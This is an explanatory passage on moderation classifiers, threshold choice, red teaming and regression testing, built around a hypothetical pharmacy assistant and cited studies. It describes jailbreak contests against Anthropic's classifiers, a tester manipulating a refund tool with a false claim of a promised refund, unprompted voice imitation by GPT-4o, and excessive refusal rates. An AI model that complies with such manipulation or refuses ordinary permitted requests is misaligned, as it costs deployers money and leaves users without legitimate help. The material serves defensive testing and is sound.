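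A model given the deployer's policy may still apply its own general idea of harm. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this by giving models three criteria, one at a time. The first prohibits offensive wording, the second harmful intent, and the third practical instructions for doing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" violates the intent criterion but not the instructions criterion, because it gives no instructions. Llama 3.1 classified it as unsafe under both.

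Zhang and colleagues ran four general-purpose models on four existing collections of text. On the ToxicChat messages, the models agreed with the original all-in-one labels 90% to 94% of the time. When a message called for different verdicts on intent and instructions, GPT-5.2 got both right 17% of the time, Qwen 2.5 15%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 7% and Llama 3.1 6%. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The models did worse because they tended to give the same verdict whichever criterion they received. On the other three collections, they got both verdicts right for 22% to 53% of such messages.

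The experiment determined the correct verdicts by applying fixed rules to scores from GPT-4.1. Five people checked 200 examples, and their majority verdict agreed with the rules 84% of the time on intent and 98% on instructions, so some of the apparent errors on intent are probably disagreements about the correct label. None of the four models was a dedicated guard model, and gpt-oss-safeguard might do better because OpenAI trained it to follow policies. But the pharmacy's policy depends on separating intent from instructions, because customers must be able to say that they feel suicidal and the assistant must not tell them a lethal dose. Before relying on a guard model, the pharmacy should test it with pairs of rules that require different verdicts on the same message and check whether its verdict changes.

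### Choosing a threshold when violations are rare

A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable messages. How much the extra flags matter depends on the base rate, which is the share of all messages that actually break the policy. At the pharmacy, the base rate is 1,000 in 1,000,000. The table compares two invented settings for the pharmacy's classifier.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
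|---|---|---|
| Share of violations caught | 90% | 70% |
| Share of acceptable messages flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correct flags a day | 900 | 700 |
| False flags a day | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 41% |
| Violations that pass | 100 | 300 |

With the low threshold, about eleven of every twelve messages the classifier flags are acceptable, because it flags 1% of the 999,000 acceptable messages, which far outnumber the harmful ones. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of violations caught and *f* the share of acceptable messages flagged, the share of flags that are correct is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If half of the pharmacy's messages were harmful, about 99% of the flags at the low threshold would be correct. Test sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, so a deployer who reads a benchmark result can easily overestimate the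 share of flags that will be correct in use.

The low threshold suits a mild action, such as adding a safety notice or sending the message to a slower check. It doesn't suit automatic blocking, which would wrongly turn away nearly 10,000 customers a day. Human review would be possible but expensive. At a minute each, 10,890 flags would occupy about 23 people working eight-hour days, and reviewers who see eleven false alarms for each real violation may soon stop looking carefully.

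The high threshold suits blocking if the pharmacy can tolerate 999 wrongly blocked messages a day and lets customers rephrase. Three or four reviewers could handle its 1,699 flags. The threshold would still be a poor basis for closing accounts automatically, because most of the flagged customers would be innocent.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives a formula for comparing such settings. The loss per message is (1 − π)FA + πλMiss, where π is the base rate, FA the false-positive rate, Miss the share of violations that pass, and λ how bad a miss is relative to a false positive. Going from the high to the low threshold adds 8,991 false flags and catches 200 more violations, so the low threshold is better only if a miss is at least 45 times as bad as a false flag. That seems plausible for a message about a lethal dose but doubtful for a rude one, which is a reason to set the threshold separately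 for each category. If the two errors are equally bad, the loss is lowest when nothing is flagged.

The pharmacy can also combine two classifiers, as OpenAI does. Suppose a slower guard model rechecks the 10,890 messages flagged at the low threshold, catches 90% of the real violations among them and wrongly confirms 5% of the rest. That would leave 810 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so 62% of the flags would be correct. The two classifiers together would miss 190 violations, fewer than with the high threshold alone. This calculation assumes that the guard model does no worse on messages that are hard for the first classifier, which may be optimistic.

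### What happens when researchers measure the errors

Hu set out to measure the two kinds of error separately. Safety-Flag combines about 200 items from each of seven existing test sets, with harmful and harmless items in roughly equal numbers, and asks every model whether to flag each one. The harmless items include requests that only look dangerous and ordinary remarks about minorities. These are six of the general-purpose models in the test:

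| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 86.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 84.7% |

Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-mini differ by only two points in accuracy, but Gemma flags almost five times as many harmless items, and GPT-4.1-mini misses more than three times as many harmful ones. Accuracy alone therefore gives a deployer little basis for choosing between them.

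Even at GPT-4.1-mini's false-positive rate, the lowest in the table, the pharmacy would get about 57,000 false flags a day alongside 751 correct ones. The real number of false flags would probably be much lower, since most of the pharmacy's messages are about parcels and Hu's harmless items come from tests that are meant to be hard. The pharmacy can only find out how much lower by measuring the rate on its own traffic.

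Hu also tested four dedicated guard models. All of them flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so its miss rate is partly due to the same mismatch that affected OpenAI's service in the ExpGuard test. Hu didn't test OpenAI's endpoint. Most of the models in the study are small and fairly old, and the items are single messages in English, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the best classifier available today would perform.

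Hu also measured calibration, which is how closely a classifier's scores match the real probability of a violation. If a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are violations. All six openly available general-purpose models were overconfident. Adjusting each model's scores with a single number cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdict.

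This correction depends on the mix of messages. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation in a test set where half the items are harmful, the same score means a chance of just under 1% at the pharmacy, assuming its harmful and harmless messages otherwise resemble those in the test set. OpenAI also describes its endpoint's scores as calibrated, but the pharmacy would be unwise to read them as probabilities before checking them against its own messages.

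Scores can also help decide which messages a person should review. When Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least confident about, Gemma's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's was still 24.7%, because it was often confident when it was wrong. The pharmacy could never send half its traffic to reviewers, but it could use the same method to choose a much smaller share.

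### Errors that fall on particular groups

An average can also hide who is harmed by the mistakes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) examined five commercial services for detecting hate speech, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which offers Perspective. They sent the services more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four collections of hateful and harmless text.

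They found that the services often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", as a sign of hate. As a result, the services flagged people who were arguing against hate speech or using a reclaimed slur about themselves, and missed hateful statements that avoided the obvious words. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, though only 200 were toxic. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen, a collection of mostly indirect hate speech, but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

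Perspective's result was partly due to the threshold. Given one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen statement, it scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, so its scores distinguished hateful from harmless statements much better than its verdicts did. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds. But a different threshold wouldn't help with a group whose harmless messages get high scores, because lowering it to catch more hate would also block more of that group's harmless messages.

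The pharmacy could have this problem without noticing. Suppose 20,000 of its daily messages, or 2%, mention being gay or transgender, perhaps in questions about HIV prevention or hormone treatment, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of them. Those 2,000 messages would make up a fifth of all false flags under the low threshold, but the overall false-positive rate could still be 1%.

OpenAI replaced its model the month after the audit ended, so the audit's figures don't describe the current endpoint. For an earlier version, the company tried to reduce this bias by training on 69,000 artificial sentences, including insults aimed at groups of people and the same insults aimed at objects such as a blanket. The model's accuracy measure for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI still acknowledges that its models may be biased, and its 2026 information sheet gives no error rates by group.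 The sheet reports better results than the previous model in 98% of the 40 languages tested, but a deployer can't infer from this how many violations the classifier misses in a particular language, such as Khmer. A deployer with many customers in one language or community would have to test that itself.

### Review and appeal

False positives are fairly easy to find, since a reviewer can look through the flagged messages, but misses are much harder. With the low threshold, 100 violations are among the 989,110 messages that the classifier didn't flag, so a reviewer who read these at random would find about one in every 10,000. Reading messages that scored just below the threshold and following up complaints is more productive, but neither method will find a violation that scored close to zero and nobody reported.

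Appeals have a similar bias. A customer whose question the application blocked has a reason to complain, while someone who got a drug he shouldn't have will keep quiet. If the pharmacy adjusted its threshold only in response to appeals, it would keep raising the threshold and never learn about the violations it missed.

An appeal is useful only if the customer knows what she is disputing. The developer who challenged OpenAI's automated cyber warning did not know this. Kath and colleagues describe language models that summarise the evidence for a reviewer and draft an explanation based on the written policy. A guard model can help by outputting the rule it applied, but OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. The reviewer should therefore compare the original message with the rule before reading the model's explanation, and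 the pharmacy should give the customer the reviewer's reason.

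## Red teaming: searching for failures on purpose

A violation that scores close to zero and nobody reports could go unnoticed at the pharmacy for years. Red teaming means looking for such failures before customers run into them. With the owner's permission, testers try to get a dangerous answer, see another customer's data or misuse a tool, and record what worked.

The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, when a red team played the Soviet Union and a "blue team" played the United States. Computer security adopted the term, and AI companies followed, but they have not agreed on what it covers. A 2023 US executive order defined red teaming as organised testing meant to uncover weaknesses in an AI system, a definition that fits almost any careful test. OpenAI's guide for developers limits it to adversarial, abusive or unexpected inputs. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based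 Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, also includes harmless questions, such as confusing ones an ordinary user might ask.

All of these involve a deliberate search for failures. Permission matters because a tester and an attacker may type the same words. OpenAI tells customers of its red-teaming service to submit only what they own or have authority to test.

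### What companies have called red teaming

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) investigated what people in AI do under the name of red teaming. They studied public reports of six exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4 and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also classified 104 research papers and read the comments that companies, academics and others had sent to NIST.

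The six exercises differed widely. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to choose what to test next. One exercise looked for risks to national security, but broad goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common. The results depended on who did the testing.

| Testers | Time | Usual access | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | Few limits; two reports mention six to seven months | The provider's programming interface, sometimes with safeguards removed | Explored risks in more detail |
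| Crowdworkers or event visitors | About 30 to 50 minutes a task | The provider's programming interface | Favoured harms that were quick to produce |
| Language models | Limited mainly by computing power | The model's weights | Covered only the kinds of offence that the scoring classifier knew |

In every exercise, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Only three of the six reports included examples, and none gave the full cost. It was often hard to tell whether anyone had fixed the problems.

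None of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led to a decision not to release the model. The researchers could study only what companies had disclosed, and a company that abandons a product after a bad test has little reason to publish a report about it. This weakens the finding as evidence of complacency.

The 104 research papers varied just as much. In 20 of them, people wrote and judged the prompts by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. The rest used automated searches or attacked a particular part of a model. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaks of private data.

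Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They still think companies should red-team, and they propose questions to settle before, during and after an exercise. Their evidence is from 2024 or earlier and mostly concerns models, but the questions suit applications too. If the pharmacy announces that it has red-teamed its assistant, a customer learns little unless she also knows who tested it, which version they tested, how long they spent and what they were looking for.

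### Where other kinds of test begin

Several other kinds of test also find failures, and a deployer may need all of them.

| Activity | What happens | Example at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality test | Developers check that the application does its job | Does the assistant find the right parcel? |
| Benchmark | A program runs fixed inputs and applies a scoring rule | What share of 200 questions about medicines does it answer correctly? |
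| Penetration test | Security specialists try to break into a computer system | Can an outsider reach the customer database? |
| Bug bounty | The owner pays outsiders who report flaws | A customer earns a reward for reporting that he could see someone else's order |
| Red teaming | Testers search for failures and adapt to what they see | Can a tester get a dangerous dose out of the assistant in two weeks of trying? |

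Red teaming and penetration testing can overlap. Microsoft's AI red team found that a video-processing application relied on an outdated component, through which an attacker might have reached the company's internal systems. A penetration tester could have found the same flaw. IMDA uses "red teaming" only for tests of what the application writes. That makes the work easier to divide, but both teams could then miss a flaw like the one in Lenovo's chatbot, which required a manipulated answer and a poorly secured web page.

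In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) count public challenges with prizes as a form of red teaming, but otherwise describe planned campaigns in which the company chooses the testers and the areas to cover. In a bug bounty, outsiders choose what to test, so they may never check an area such as children's doses.

IMDA compares a benchmark to an exam, which covers the failures its writers expected. Finding rare failures this way takes many prompts. IMDA estimates that it takes roughly 10,000 prompts per category of risk to detect, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. That estimate is too low, because 10,000 randomly chosen prompts would give a tester only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. Red teamers try to find failures with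 fewer prompts by looking where they are most likely.

Running a fixed list of hostile prompts is a benchmark, although OpenAI's guide describes red teaming as the use of "adversarial test cases", which would seem to include it. Suppose the pharmacy buys a list of 500 prompts, and a script sends them to the assistant every night and scores the answers. The script sends the same next prompt whatever the assistant has just answered, so it measures performance on those 500 inputs and doesn't search for anything. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such lists capture the behaviour people knew about when they wrote them, while models and attacks keep changing.

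Red teaming differs from running a fixed script because an answer can change the next attempt, whether or not a person is typing. Someone who develops the 500 prompts by experimenting on the pharmacy's assistant is red teaming, and so is a program that uses each answer to rewrite its next prompt. The nightly script is still worth running, because it takes little effort and could reveal a failure that nobody at the pharmacy knew about. But if the pharmacy did nothing else, it would mislead customers by saying it had red-teamed the assistant.

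### An exercise on the pharmacy's assistant

Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works, and Ahmad and colleagues describe how the outside experts OpenAI recruits work. Both are companies' accounts of their own practice, and neither reports what share of exercises found serious problems or of findings led to repairs, so they are more useful as practical advice than as evidence that red teaming works.

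The pharmacy would begin with a threat model, which sets out who might cause what harm, and how. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards, because this is more likely to produce findings that matter in practice. The pharmacy might choose three harms: a child gets the wrong dose, a customer sees someone else's prescription, and the refund tool pays money it shouldn't. It would then list the people who could cause them, such as a tired parent, a fraudster, or a supplier who can edit product descriptions.

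The tired parent belongs on the list even though she isn't attacking the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does, and that most safety research overlooks these accidents.

Next, the pharmacy decides the scope, including which version to test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testers with an early model can learn what it does without safeguards, but later changes may make their findings obsolete. Testing the released product shows what users get, but users are already exposed to any failures. The pharmacy could instead build a complete copy of its assistant with the real instructions and filters, but with invented customers and a refund tool that moves no money. It should also check the provider's rules on testing, because two weeks of hostile messages might look like the repeated violations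 for which OpenAI blocks whole organisations.

IMDA recommends testing both the application's output and its components. In an output test, testers judge the application's responses without examining how it produced them. In a component test, they examine one part, such as a filter or the document search, either by testing it alone or by removing it and seeing what changes. Component tests can reveal faults behind a good answer. For example, the assistant might give the right dose despite retrieving the wrong leaflet, and the same fault could lead it to give another customer the wrong dose.

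Testers should examine filters the same way. Suppose the input filter blocks a tester's request for a prescription drug, so the application passes the output test. The testers can switch the filter off in the test copy and send the request again. If the model refuses, the pharmacy has two safeguards against that request. If the model complies, only the filter was stopping the request, and a change to its threshold could let it through. Component tests can't replace output tests, because a weakness in the model may not be exploitable in the finished application, and some attacks succeed only by combining weaknesses in several parts.

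The threat model determines which testers are needed. The pharmacy needs pharmacists to test the advice on doses, a specialist in attacks on language models to test the refund tool, and some ordinary customers. Testers' languages and backgrounds matter too. In late 2024, IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence had experts from nine Asian countries test models in their own languages for cultural stereotypes. They found that biased answers were not uncommon in everyday use, without any attack, and that gender bias was the most common kind. A team of English-speaking engineers would probably have missed much of this bias.

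Outside testers can reduce conflicts of interest, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may not be able to afford campaigns like OpenAI's. OpenAI has since brought in assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its own models, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own staff may never recommend cancelling a release, while outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to enforce it. The pharmacy should therefore decide before testing starts who can postpone the launch and which results would require it.

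Testers record every message, answer, retrieved document and tool call, along with the version they tested. Some failures appear only in a long conversation. Microsoft's testers, for example, played users who had lost a loved one or were thinking of harming themselves. A fixed list of messages works badly for such conversations because each message depends on the previous reply. Testers also need to repeat important attempts, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. To check an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. This work can be distressing, so all three organisations recommend support for testers, and IMDA suggests limiting their exposure.

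Someone then has to judge the answers. IMDA advises using a simple scale, because testers apply complicated ones inconsistently. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can judge simple matters well, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. At the pharmacy, a model could pick out rude answers, but a pharmacist should judge the doses. IMDA also suggests recording how often the application refuses. The pharmacy should separate justified refusals from unnecessary ones, because otherwise an assistant that refused every question about medicines would appear to do very well.

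Some findings will not fit any existing rule. When outside testers tried the spoken version of GPT-4o, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built safeguards and a test for this behaviour. The pharmacy might similarly discover that its assistant reassures people about symptoms that need a doctor, and need to write a new rule before it can count this as a failure.

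The pharmacy rates severity by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Suppose a question about a child's dose gets a dangerous answer in 3 of 50 repetitions. If 200 parents a day asked a similar question, about 12 would get a dangerous answer. This failure is far more serious than an insult that a tester obtained after an hour of provocation. According to IMDA, human oversight lowers the likelihood of harm, so having a pharmacist review children's doses would lower the severity rating, provided the pharmacist was still reading the drafts carefully.

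The red-teaming report should let someone else reproduce each finding. OpenAI asks its testers for the prompt, the answer, the type of risk, and a risk level with the reason for it. Feffer and colleagues would add the resources used, the planned repairs, and any important risks that the team knowingly left untested. Listing the untested risks helps keep readers from assuming that a product is safe because the report contains few findings.

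Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. The pharmacy's developers might fix the dose problem by showing the leaflet's exact text, and the refund problem by adding a check to the tool. The testers then repeat the original attempts, try variations and ask some ordinary questions, because a fix can create new faults or make the assistant refuse harmless requests. Microsoft went through several rounds of testing and fixing with its Phi-3 models. OpenAI also turns testers' prompts into automated tests that it can rerun easily, although these gradually become a fixed list with the weakness described above.

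### People and programs as testers

Programs can send prompts much faster than people can write them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and manual attacks on Crucible, a website where users try to solve puzzles by getting round a language model's protections. The researchers work for the security firm Dreadnode, which runs the site. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles. About 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried.

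For each puzzle, the researchers checked whether each user had used a program at any point. In the results, the number in the first row is an estimate from the paper's averages.

| Approach | User-and-puzzle combinations | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |
| Program only | 160 | 76.9% |

The paper's main comparison is between success rates of 69.5% with automation and 47.6% without. The first figure includes users who also worked by hand. Programs did especially well at puzzles that called for systematic exploration. In some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times as fast as programs.

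The 22-point gap probably overstates the benefit of using a program, because users chose their own approach and those who can write a program for the task are likely to be more skilled and persistent. The gap is also harder to interpret because Mulla and colleagues had no direct record of who used a program. They inferred it from behaviour, using rules, a trained classifier and two language models. The rules initially labelled a session of more than 1,000 messages as automated and one of ten or fewer as manual, so someone who typed three messages and gave up would usually count as a manual failure.

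*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why human testers and automated attacks are generally hard to compare. Human testers range from beginners to experts, so their average result may understate what a skilled attacker can do. Counting attempts puts programs at a disadvantage, because they often make orders of magnitude more attempts but may still finish sooner.

The puzzles also suit programs better than the pharmacy's problem does, because Crucible can verify automatically that a user has solved one. The pharmacy can do something similar for refunds, since its records show whether the tool would have paid. But it has no automatic check for advice that is subtly wrong for a two-year-old. If a program produced 10,000 answers about doses, either a pharmacist would have to read them all, or a model that may make the same mistakes as the assistant would have to judge them.

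Microsoft's red team combines automated and human testing. Its free tool, PyRIT, generates variations on a prompt, runs attacks and scores answers, while people set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against using the tool to remove people from the process. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) also argues that automation should support human testers, partly because the field has no standard definition of success that a program could aim for. Some developers are nevertheless automating more of the process. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), an AI agent runs the tests and a person sets the overall direction.

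Singapore's Changi Airport had the testing company Prism Eval try automated red teaming on its customer-service chatbot. The airport and the company chose six kinds of unwanted behaviour, including misinformation and help with illegal activities. Prism Eval's software then wrote prompts, had a model score the chatbot's replies and refined the prompts in response. IMDA presents this as a model exercise but doesn't report how many failures the test found, so the case shows how a deployer can organise such a test but not how much the deployer gains from it. IMDA adds that future tests would benefit from techniques better suited to the chatbot's setting.

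Deployers can now get tools of this kind from their model provider. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo, a company whose free software tests language-model applications. Promptfoo's project page now describes it as part of OpenAI and still open source. OpenAI's red-teaming guide points developers to the free software and offers large customers a managed service.

Promptfoo can be used for both benchmarking and red teaming. Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo* explains that developers can write prompts and expected results into a file, and the software runs them against the application and checks the answers. They can also run the same file on two versions to compare them before an update. Both of these uses are benchmarks. Promptfoo can also generate new hostile test cases for a particular application, which is closer to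 a search for failures if the results influence what it tries next.

A deployer that uses Promptfoo to test an OpenAI model is relying on the provider's own tool. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, have promised to keep supporting models from many providers, and anyone can inspect the tests because the code is public. Even so, the pharmacy would be wise to have its pharmacists write some of the test cases, since a general tool is unlikely to test for the mistakes that would hurt the pharmacy's customers most.

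## How findings pass between red teaming, moderation and design

If the assistant answers a pharmacist's test question with a wrong dose, it will keep giving that dose until someone changes the application. The table compares what each of the three practices contributes and what it needs from the other two. "Design" here means the decisions that safety best practices recommend.

| | Design | Moderation | Red teaming |
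|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Developers decide before launch, and the limits then apply all the time | On each message or answer | During an exercise, before launch or after a change |
| What it changes | What the application can do | Which messages and answers get through | What the deployer knows |
| What it produces | Permissions, instructions, review steps | Scores, flags and blocked content | Failures that someone else can reproduce |
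| What it needs from the others | Evidence of which limits are missing | A policy, an application that acts on flags, and examples of misses | Real cases to start from, and someone to make repairs |
| How it fails | The limit doesn't cover the harm, or gets in honest users' way | Misses and false positives | Testers overlook a failure, or nobody repairs it |

Design restricts what an application can do and moderation blocks some of what passes through it, but red teaming only reveals failures to the deployer. Customers can run into a failure just as easily after a tester reports it, until someone fixes it. The number of findings in a red-teaming report is therefore a poor guide to the product's safety unless the report also records the repairs.

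Design and moderation also produce knowledge. The pharmacy can learn about its customers from flagged messages and from refund requests that the software rejects. But a filter blocks messages whether or not anyone reads the log.

### An unjustified refund

Suppose the pharmacy's refund tool pays whatever amount the model requests. In the test copy of the application, a tester plays a customer who has opened a $20 parcel. She tells the assistant that a supervisor promised her $60, and the tool pays $60. She repeats the conversation 50 times and gets $60 in 20 of them. The records show no hidden instruction in any document, so the failure came from the model accepting her claim and the tool not checking the amount.

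The developers consider four repairs.

| Repair | What it stops | What can still happen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter rule against messages about promised refunds | This story in these words | The same story in other words | Blocks customers who really did get a promise |
| A new instruction in the system prompt | Most attempts | Success on a later attempt | Very little |
| A refund limit in the tool | Every payment above the order's price | A $20 refund for the opened parcel | Some programming |
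| Human approval of every refund | Whatever the reviewer notices | Whatever a tired reviewer approves | Staff time and delay |

The filter rule is the quickest to add, so it is useful in an emergency. Microsoft advises deployers to block problem prompts as soon as they find them, then investigate and put a lasting fix in place. If customers were already using the assistant, the pharmacy could add the rule within the hour, or switch off the refund tool until the developers had fixed it.

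Suppose the new instruction cuts the tester's success from 20 attempts in 50 to 2 in 50. Each conversation is then much less likely to produce a refund, but a fraudster can start as many conversations as the pharmacy allows. With a 4% chance each time, 50 independent attempts would give him an 87% chance of at least one refund.

Human approval could stop the overpayment if the reviewer compared the amount with the order. If the pharmacy pays 2,000 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take more than eight full-time reviewers, who still couldn't see whether a parcel was open. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes approval gates for "sensitive or irreversible actions", a description that hardly fits a $20 refund.

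The pharmacy should choose the limit in the tool, because it blocks refunds above the order's price whatever the customer says. Very few honest customers need more than they paid, and staff can deal with those who do. The pharmacy can still lose at most the price of the opened parcel. It can accept that loss or inspect returns before it pays.

The instruction is also worth adding, because without it the assistant might promise $60 that the tool won't pay, and the customer would have a fair complaint.

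### Keeping the refund as a test

The pharmacy should keep this case as a regression test, which developers run after every change to check that a past failure hasn't returned. Changing the system prompt, rewriting the tool or moving to the provider's next model could bring the failure back.

The developers turn one case into several tests. The simplest bypasses the model and sends the tool a request for $60 on a $20 order, which the tool must reject every time. A second test replays the tester's conversation 50 times and counts how often the assistant promises more than $20. Microsoft calls this kind of figure a defect rate, the percentage of test cases whose results exceed a chosen severity. If the assistant makes no such promise in 50 attempts, the true rate could still be nearly 6%.

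The pharmacy also needs a test in which an honest customer returns an unopened parcel and gets her $20 refund. Otherwise, a developer could pass the other tests by disabling refunds.

Deployers can automate much of this. Microsoft's report introduces ASSERT, free software that turns a written description of an application's intended behavior into tests that developers can rerun. Microsoft (2025) also promotes an automated red-teaming agent that teams can run during development to catch regressions. Neither source measures how many regressions the tools catch. In its notes on a related service, Microsoft warns that automated evaluations were not designed to replace manual red teaming and that people should review the results before launch.

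### From live traffic to new tests

Findings also pass from moderation to the testers. Suppose the classifier flags 40 messages in a week from people asking for a prescription slimming drug by a nickname that the pharmacy's policy doesn't mention. Most scored just above the threshold, so similar messages have probably scored just below it. A reviewer confirms the flags and gives the nickname to the testers, who try other spellings and longer conversations and find that the classifier misses a third of these attempts. The pharmacy then adds the nickname to its policy and keeps the testers' attempts as tests.

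The reviewer should save some false flags too, because a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on a test set containing only violations. For example, a customer who asks whether the same drug is safe with her blood-pressure tablets has done nothing wrong, and the correct result is to let her message through.

If developers use every new case to adjust the classifier, they will have none left to measure it fairly. They should set some cases aside and use them only for measurement.

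Tests built from flagged messages have a serious gap, because they leave out everything the classifier missed. The unjustified refund is one example, and in live use it might first show up as a discrepancy in the accounts. The pharmacy therefore also needs test cases from complaints, disputed payments and user reports. Microsoft suggests buttons that let users mark an answer as inaccurate or incomplete. Its Foundry tools can also record each step an agent takes, including tool calls and their results, so a developer can find where a refund went wrong.

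Serious incidents are another source of findings. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company uses its analysis of an incident to change the affected system and update the rules for ranking later reports. Every incident in 2024 involved malicious use, and none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. Ordinary use may have caused no serious harm that year, or the harm may have gone unreported, since a security team is less likely to hear about a parent who followed bad advice than about an attack. A deployer that built its tests only from incidents could therefore be badly prepared for harm from ordinary use.

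### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented example of the whole cycle comes from Anthropic, a model provider. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers began with a written policy, which they call a constitution, that lists permitted and restricted content. For example, it permits listing common medications but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers for each category, and the researchers used translations, paraphrases and imitations of known jailbreaks to vary the examples. They then trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway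 through. This avoids the delay the pharmacy would face if it held back each answer until it was complete.

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most or all harmful questions in a field. Participants had ten questions to try. The researchers estimate that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and their central estimate is 4,720 hours. These figures may be too high because the researchers calibrated them with participants' own reports. None of the 113 submissions got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

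The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. At that rate the pharmacy would refuse 440,000 messages a day, so the result showed that the defence could be strong, but not that it was practical to use.

Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers on more varied examples. They tested the revised version automatically, using kinds of attack absent from its training. Anthropic then opened a protected model to public attack for a week in February 2025 and published the results in a web article, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper. A successor followed in 2026.

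| Version and test | Result | Refusals | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype: 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% of traffic | Too high for practical use |
| Revised version: automated attacks | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 percentage points more | 23.7% more |
| Public demonstration: 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak | Not reported | Not reported |
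| Successor: about 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% more |

The 44% refusal rate and the later 0.38-point increase are not directly comparable, because the revised version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the original, broader policy, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is still a very large improvement. The 0.38-point increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was too small to distinguish from chance.

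The public demonstration revealed a weakness that the automated score of 4.4% had not. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, and one used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that an automated grader told participants how they were doing, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could update them and investigate users who kept triggering them. Both points are reasonable, though the second assumes that someone would notice in time.

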